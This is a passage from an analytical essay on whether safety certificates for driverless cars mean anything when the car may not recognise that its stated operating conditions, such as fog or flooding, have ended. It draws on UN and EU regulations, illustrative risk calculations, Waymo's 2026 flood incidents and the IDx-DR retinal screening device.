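Regulation 157 is the most specific about sensors. Paragraph 7.1.1 requires the manufacturer to declare how far ahead the system can detect other road users, which must be at least 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h, and a technical service verifies the distance. Paragraph 7.1.3 requires strategies for weather that reduces this range, such as slowing down, refusing to switch on or handing control back to the driver. The manufacturer describes these strategies and the technical service assesses them, but the regulation sets no fog density at which the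 system must react. The standard tests take place in conditions that allow the system to switch on, so a car can pass them without being tested in the weather it is supposed to detect.

Regulation 157 also requires self-checks that confirm the system's performance at all times. It gives the example of checking that the system has detected an object at the declared range at least once since the car started. This tests perception and could expose a camera that was dirty before the trip, but not fog that the car enters an hour later.

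The approval rules cover a blocked sensor under more general wording. A single perception malfunction should not cause a hazardous event, even when no component has failed, and the manufacturer has to describe how the design prevents this and show that it is safe.

Under Annex III of the EU regulation, any requirement in Annex II "may be checked by means of tests". An authority could therefore drive a vehicle into artificial fog to see whether it stops, but this clause does not require it to. The authority must, however, use spot checks and tests to verify that the safety argument meets the requirements and that the manufacturer has built what it describes.

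The regulation is stricter about avoiding collisions. When the scenario is relevant to the car's operational design domain (ODD), a car closing at 60 km/h on a vehicle that cuts in must avoid hitting it if the time to collision is more than 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. This applies "independently of environmental conditions", provided the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A test in heavy rain would show whether the car still perceives well enough at that distance, but not whether it can detect when the rain has become too heavy.

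According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance on paragraph 8.3.3.1 of Regulation 185 allows assessors to confirm the manufacturer's claims with tests "within, at the boundary of or outside the ODD". The tests may be virtual if the simulation is suited to them. A test in simulated fog is only as informative as the simulation's model of how fog affects each sensor, and a monitor may respond differently to real fog.

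The manufacturer must also run sufficient tests of the vehicle's fallback response (paragraph 7.3.2.14). An earlier draft of the guidance referred to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. An April 2026 revision removed that reference and instead encourages manufacturers to explain which scenarios they chose and why that number is enough. The removal matters when a fault must be rare, because ten successful stops in fog would still be compatible with a failure rate of about one in four.

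The UK found another gap in Regulation 185 in September 2026. Some requirements in sections 6 and 7 have no specific counterpart in section 8, which sets out how authorities assess compliance, and some assessment provisions in section 8 have no matching requirement. The UK asked whether to align section 8 with the requirements, simplify it or remove it. Until the group decides, one authority could examine a requirement much more rigorously than another.

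### What manufacturers record and report

Regulation 185 and the GTR require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles continuously and report on their performance, and vehicles must carry a device that stores safety data. The draft guidance includes an entry on operation outside the ODD. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a compromise that replaced "violation" in this entry with "failure to meet the ODD conditions".

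The EU regulation lists 17 occurrences that the system must record, including emergency operation, collisions, failures and safety stops, with the reason where appropriate. If a vehicle drives through fog without detecting it and nothing goes wrong, the drive may not leave an entry, as with Tesla's alert logs. The manufacturer could still identify the drive by comparing the vehicle's route with weather records.

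It is also unsettled how to record what a vehicle does after it detects that it has left its permitted conditions. The UK paper on mitigated risk conditions sets out three options for one class of system. The group that will revise the rules has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, and its first official meeting begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026.

### When the driver has to recognise the conditions

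For supervised driver assistance, the UN rules rely on the driver to notice environmental conditions that affect the system, which may not recognise all of them. The introduction to the rules on driver control assistance (EUR-Lex version) states that such systems "only assist the driver but never replace the driver". The driver therefore remains responsible for controlling the car throughout.

An automated system that fails to detect fog has not met a requirement of its approval, while a supervised system with identical cameras and software may still be working within its acknowledged limits. This distinction depends on the supervised system having a driver who knows what it cannot detect.

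The drafting group has also listed transitions from automated driving to driver assistance for further work. In such a transition, the job of judging the weather would pass from the car to the driver, possibly just as the weather is getting worse.

### United States federal law

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, without prior government approval. No federal standard requires an automated driving system to recognise the limits of its ODD, or sets a test for doing so. NHTSA acts after sale, through crash reports, defect investigations like the Tesla one, and recalls.

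The United States helped draft the GTR and supported it, but has not made it binding at home. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on whether the text conflicts with existing federal standards and how it might affect innovation. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. According to its October summary on GlobalAutoRegs, possible chapters include the safety case, system capabilities, testing methods and monitoring after deployment. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend it.

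## Whether a certificate limited to stated conditions means anything

A driverless car's safety certificate covers only stated conditions, such as clear weather on mapped city streets. If the car cannot tell whether those conditions hold, it will sometimes keep driving when they don't, and passengers will not know which of their trips the certificate covers. The objection is that such a certificate offers little protection, however thorough the tests behind it were. In a similar case from aviation, the Pitot probes on Air France 447 met an icing standard that ended at 30,000 feet, although airliners routinely cruised higher.

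How much this matters in practice depends on how much driving falls outside *C* and how dangerous that driving is.

### The risk from excluded driving

Four quantities determine the risk:

- *d* is the share of requested miles that fall in excluded conditions.
- *m* is the share of those excluded miles that the car drives anyway, because its monitor misses the change.
- *r*_in is the crash rate inside the permitted conditions.
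- *r*_out is the crash rate outside them.

Suppose for now that the car refuses every excluded mile it recognises and that refusing carries no risk. The overall risk per mile requested is then

*R* = (1 − *d*) *r*_in + *d* *m* *r*_out

The numbers in this calculation and the ones that build on it are illustrative. Suppose 2% of requested miles are in excluded conditions, and the crash rate is 1 per million miles inside the stated conditions and 50 outside them. If the monitor misses 30% of the excluded miles, *R* = 0.98 + 0.30 = 1.28 crashes per million miles. The missed miles are 0.6% of the total but account for 23% of the crashes. Without any monitor, *R* would be 1.98.

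Now suppose a regulator accepts an added risk of at most 5% of *r*_in. The term *d* *m* *r*_out must then stay below 0.05, so *m* can be at most 0.05 / (0.02 × 50) = 5%. The limit depends heavily on the local climate:

| Share of miles in excluded conditions | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% (no monitor needed) |
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% |

The same certificate can therefore be worth a lot in a desert city and little in a foggy port. At *d* = 10%, a car that fails to recognize 30% of the excluded miles has 2.4 crashes per million miles, and 1.5 of them happen outside the certified conditions.

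A certificate for *C* cannot establish the overall risk, as the objection says, because it covers only *r*_in. But calculating the overall risk still requires *r*_in, and the other quantities can come from other evidence. Weather records give an estimate of *d*, and tests can measure *m*. The crash rate outside the conditions, *r*_out, is the hardest to establish because companies avoid driving outside them. If *r*_out were 500 instead of 50, the acceptable miss rate at *d* = 2% would drop from 5% to 0.5%.

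### When the monitor misses the worst conditions

The formula multiplies an average miss rate by an average crash rate. This gives the right answer only if the monitor is equally good in moderate and severe conditions.

Suppose three quarters of the excluded miles are moderate, with 20 crashes per million miles, and one quarter are severe, with 140. The average is still 50. The three monitors below all miss 30% of the excluded miles:

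| Monitor | Moderate miles missed | Severe miles missed | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both | 30% | 30% | 1.28 |
| Worse at severe conditions | 20% | 60% | 1.46 |
| Better at severe conditions | 38% | 6% | 1.14 |

The average of *m* × *r*_out equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance, which is positive when the monitor misses the dangerous conditions most often.

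Either pattern can occur. The best image monitor that Keser and colleagues tested caught all the dense fog and missed a third of the light fog, like the last monitor in the table. Glare in the Tesla investigation looks more like the second, since FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead and the monitor gave no warning or reacted too late. A miss rate measured in mild conditions can't show which pattern applies, and even the densest fog in the standard test for vision models is much lighter than the fog in which they fail.

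### The risk of stopping

Refusing to drive has its own risks, especially once a trip has begun. On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco, and a Waymo robotaxi stopped in front of water spouting from manholes. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that the car blocked one of the few passable lanes and made the traffic jam worse. A passenger elsewhere in the city wrote that his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach customer support.

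Cars also tend to stop at the same time, because one storm or power cut affects many of them. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that a power cut in San Francisco in 2025 left Waymo cars in the middle of streets, and that at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city. A hundred stopped cars can block ambulances and overwhelm the staff who are supposed to move them.

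To include this risk, let *s* be the number of crashes that stopping causes per million miles of driving it replaces, and let *f* be the share of permitted miles that the car gives up because of false alarms. Then

*R* = (1 − *d*)[(1 − *f*) *r*_in + *f* *s*] + *d*[*m* *r*_out + (1 − *m*) *s*]

A designer can usually lower *m* by accepting a higher *f*. These are the results for two settings of the same monitor, with *d* and the crash rates as before:

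| Setting | Crashes if stopping is fairly safe (*s* = 2) | Crashes if stopping is dangerous (*s* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 30%, false alarms in 1% | 1.32 | 1.51 |
| Misses 5%, false alarms in 5% | 1.12 | 1.66 |

The sensitive setting is better when *s* is below about 6.5. Above that, the needless stops do more harm than the missed conditions. A car that can leave the road before it stops can therefore use a more sensitive monitor than one that has to stop in its lane. Making stops safer also reduces the number of missed detections a designer has to accept.

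### Who can enforce a condition

The first reply to the objection is that the car doesn't always have to recognise *C* itself. Someone else can keep it off the road when *C* fails:

| Who enforces the condition | Conditions this suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Map software that confines the car to an area (a geofence) | Location, road type, speed limit | The map is out of date or the car misjudges its position |
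| An operator who follows the forecast | Storms, snow, widespread fog | The weather is sudden or local |
| A remote dispatcher | Problems that other cars or the public have reported | The dispatcher learns of them late or sees only the car's own camera images |
| A driver in the car | Visible changes on the road ahead | The driver is inattentive, dazzled or unaware of the car's limits |

A good outside check makes the monitor's task much easier. If an operator cancels 90% of the excluded miles in advance, *d* drops from 2% to 0.2% and the acceptable miss rate rises from 5% to 50%. However, the remaining miles will mostly involve sudden or local changes, which may be harder for the car to detect as well, so its earlier miss rate may no longer apply.

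Waymo's experience with floods in 2026 shows how far these arrangements work without a driver. On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Claims Journal (2026), it was swept into a creek. The car had detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

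The system detected the water but responded inadequately, so this was not a missed detection in the usual sense. In the risk formula, *m* still has to count every excluded mile that the car drives, whether the monitor gave no alert or the car drove on after a detection. Under a certificate that covered only the monitor's accuracy, San Antonio would have counted as a success. A camera or lidar that detects the water's surface may also get little information about its depth.

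As an immediate remedy, Waymo narrowed the approved conditions for all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. The operator thus used these controls and the map to do part of a job that the car had done badly. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

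The new limits failed within weeks, when more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during rush hour on 20 May. Waymo told the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* that streets flooded before the National Weather Service had sent an advisory (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The company added that official alerts were just one of its inputs, but the others evidently did not keep its cars away from the water either.

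One of the newspaper's videographers was in a Waymo that afternoon and got stuck three times. The car first pulled over for safety into a flooded car park. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and later chose the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. The first incident shows why the calculation should include the risk of stopping, since the car carried out its fallback but chose a place in the same excluded condition. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather forecast can predict.

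AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Atlanta service for a week. Waymo also paused service in several other cities. The recall filing supports the conclusion that Waymo had relied on restricting when and where its cars drove, and that those restrictions depended on anticipating the flood. This conclusion is narrower than that of The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods*, which describes the episode as the failure of a software patch.

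By November Waymo was acting earlier, though not always early enough. It had tracked the San Francisco storm of 18 November in advance and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, but it didn't pause the service until about 11 a.m., after the lane on Oak Street had been blocked at about 10:20. Five days later, with more storms and very high tides forecast, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service before the bad weather arrived, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. That pause enforced the condition regardless of what the cars could perceive, but it also meant that nobody in the region could get a Waymo ride, even on streets that stayed dry.

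### Certifying the monitor as well

A second reply is that the certificate can cover the system's ability to recognise *C* as well as its driving within *C*. The EU's rules already require an automated vehicle to recognise the boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD), though they set no minimum accuracy.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for treating recognition as part of safety. He and the legal scholar William Widen point out that the terms in industry standards assume a human supervisor and focus on specifically identified hazards. Koopman and Widen (2024) write that removing the driver brings "a requirement to self-enforce operational limits". On this view, showing that a driverless car is safe requires showing that it stays within its conditions, because there is no longer a driver to judge the weather.

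UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, puts much of this into practice. It requires a safety case that addresses the ODD, including how the vehicle detects and handles leaving it. It sets no maximum miss rate, but it calls for companies to choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements in service that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. To track *m*, a company could count the trips on which the car raised no alarm although weather stations recorded dense fog where it was driving.

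ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The goal is to shrink both hazardous groups, known and unknown. Hardware AI Review's *What Is an Operational Design Domain?* gives an example of a known hazardous scenario, one that lies inside the ODD but in which the system has a known performance limitation. The developer can improve the system or restrict its use, for instance by excluding operation in low sun. A restriction reduces the danger only if somebody enforces it, and a developer cannot write one for a hazard nobody has thought of. Like UL 4600, ISO 21448 leaves the numerical targets to the developer.

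Testing a monitor for a list of stated conditions is practical. To show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5% of encounters with dense fog, testers need 59 independent encounters without a miss, or 93 with one miss. By comparison, showing with the same confidence that a car has at most one crash per million miles takes about three million miles without a crash. A monitor may do well in moderate fog and badly in severe fog, so testers would need a separate set of 59 encounters for each severity, but even a long list of conditions would be manageable.

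These results are also conditional, because they apply only to fog like the fog in the test. *OOD Detection for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2025) criticises the "closed-world assumption" that training, test and run-time data come from the same distribution. A certificate for the monitor therefore has the form "detects the loss of *C* if *C*₂ holds", where *C*₂ means that the bad conditions resemble the tested ones. A third device could check *C*₂, but its test results would be conditional as well.

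The chain can end at a condition that a person can check without the car's sensors, such as which city the car is in, or at one whose failure adds little risk. The theorems on out-of-distribution detection show that, without further assumptions, it cannot end in a proof that the monitor catches every unlisted condition.

### Setting the limits wide

Designers can also make errors near the boundary harmless. Suppose a car can drive safely when visibility is at least 100 metres, but its certificate requires 200. If the monitor overestimates visibility by up to 50%, the car still stops by the time true visibility drops to 133 metres. All its missed detections then happen where driving is safe, so *r*_out for the missed miles is close to *r*_in.

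A margin works for gradual changes and bounded errors. If glare makes the monitor report 400 metres whatever the true visibility, no reasonable margin helps. A sudden change can also defeat a margin, because the car may cross the boundary into dangerous conditions before the monitor responds. The margin in this example also excludes all driving between 100 and 200 metres of visibility, which increases *d* and the number of stops.

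The car can slow down as conditions worsen instead of stopping at a single limit. Fraunhofer's *Safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains* compares this to people slowing down in a sudden downpour. A slower car needs less visibility, so the same error in the monitor's estimate matters less. A designer can also make the car drive slowly by default and go fast only while it has positive evidence of a clear view, such as detecting a road sign at the distance the map predicts. Glare that hides the sign would then slow the car even if the monitor was never trained to recognise glare.

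### An eye-screening device that rejects poor images

Medicine has an older example of a certificate that covers cases where the system refuses to give a diagnosis. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so patients need regular retinal checks. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines retinal photographs and decides without a doctor whether a patient needs to see an eye specialist. It returns one of three outputs: more than mild disease detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality.

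The trial took place at ten primary care sites and enrolled 900 people with diabetes, according to the FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Specialists graded separate, more detailed images for comparison. These are the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Patients with disease whom the software identified (sensitivity) | 173 of 198 (87.4%) |
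| Patients without it whom the software cleared (specificity) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Patients who received a result, among those with a specialist grading | 819 of 852 (96.1%) |

A poor photograph that the software accepted and misread counts as an error in the first two rows. The trial therefore tested the image check and the diagnosis together, on photographs of the quality that beginners produced. The accuracy figures apply whenever the software gives a result, and a clinic always knows whether it has given one. If the certificate had covered only good photographs, the clinic would have had to judge each photograph's quality itself.

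Whether the programme meets its sensitivity requirement depends on what happens to patients whose images are not good enough. Of 38 such patients, ten had the disease, about the same proportion as among the others. The file gives 33 rejections or missing outputs elsewhere, so these calculations are approximate. If all 38 had gone home without further care, the programme would have identified 173 of 208 patients with the disease, or 83%, which is below the trial's required 85%. If the clinics had referred all 38, it would have identified 183 of 208, or 88%. Specificity would then have fallen to about 86%, still above the required 82.5%. The label therefore includes an instruction to retest such patients immediately or refer them.

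People also enforced several conditions that the software could not check from a photograph. The FDA limited the device to one camera model and to adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinal disease. Clinic staff can check the model number on the camera and the diagnoses in the patient's file.

Rejections caused more difficulty in Thailand, where Google was testing a separate system for the same disease. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses across eleven clinics. The nurses often took photographs in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to an MIT Technology Review article on the study. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which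 was hard for those without a car or time off work. Some nurses were frustrated because they saw no sign of disease in the rejected images.

The Thai figure counts images, while the American one counts patients after repeated attempts, so comparing them doesn't show that one system was stricter. About 35% of patients in the IDx-DR trial needed at least one repeat. The important difference is that after a rejection, an American operator could try again or enlarge the pupil with eye drops, whereas a hurried Thai nurse in a badly lit room often could not get a better picture. In the terms used for cars, poor conditions were common and stopping was disruptive.

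Both studies are no longer recent, and other work has also treated rejection as part of performance. A Thai trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured the accuracy of Google's system on 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Ungradable images were one reason for referral, and specialists reviewed every image as a safeguard. A review, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, reports that 8% to 39% of images in Thailand were rejected. It also reports that the FDA cleared a competing product, EyeArt, in 2020, and that researchers later tested it on 30,000 consecutive patients in the UK. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, when the makers of IDx-DR submitted a later version, the share of patients who received a result was a primary endpoint, along with sensitivity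 and specificity.

The American figure of 96.1% may not hold in every clinic either. In a Temple University study reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics employed a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. A device that rejects almost half the photographs may still be accurate on the rest, but it screens far fewer people than expected from its trial.

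A car's certificate could take the same form as IDx-DR's and give a crash rate for all the driving the car agrees to do. In the first example, the car refuses 1.4% of the requested miles, so the rate is 1.28 / 0.986, or about 1.30 crashes per million miles driven. A passenger would not need to know whether *C* held. But the rate applies only where bad conditions are about as common as in the test. If 10% of miles were in excluded conditions, the same car would have 2.6 crashes per million miles driven. Each new city would therefore need its own estimate.

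Cars also lack much of what made this approach work for eye screening. The retina doesn't change while an operator retakes a photograph, and the disease progresses slowly enough for a referral to be a good fallback. A car has to assess its input while moving, and when it detects a condition it can't handle, it may have to stop in that condition among other vehicles.

### Responsibility after a crash

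A conditional certificate has a legal use even when the car cannot recognise the conditions. After a crash, investigators can use weather stations, witnesses and recordings from other vehicles to find out whether there was dense fog. The stated conditions then help a court decide whether the manufacturer, the operator or a driver was responsible. If companies expect to pay when their cars fail to detect that they have left those conditions, they also have a reason to reduce such failures.

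The incentive reverses if a manufacturer's responsibility ends where the permitted conditions end. Crashes that result from a missed exit are then left out of its certified record. In the first example, the company could truthfully report one crash per million miles in permitted conditions while its cars had 1.30 per million miles overall. Defining *C* more narrowly would lower the reported rate further without preventing any crashes. Regulators can remove this advantage by requiring manufacturers to report the crash rate for all miles driven and the number of miles that, according to weather records, were driven outside the permitted conditions.
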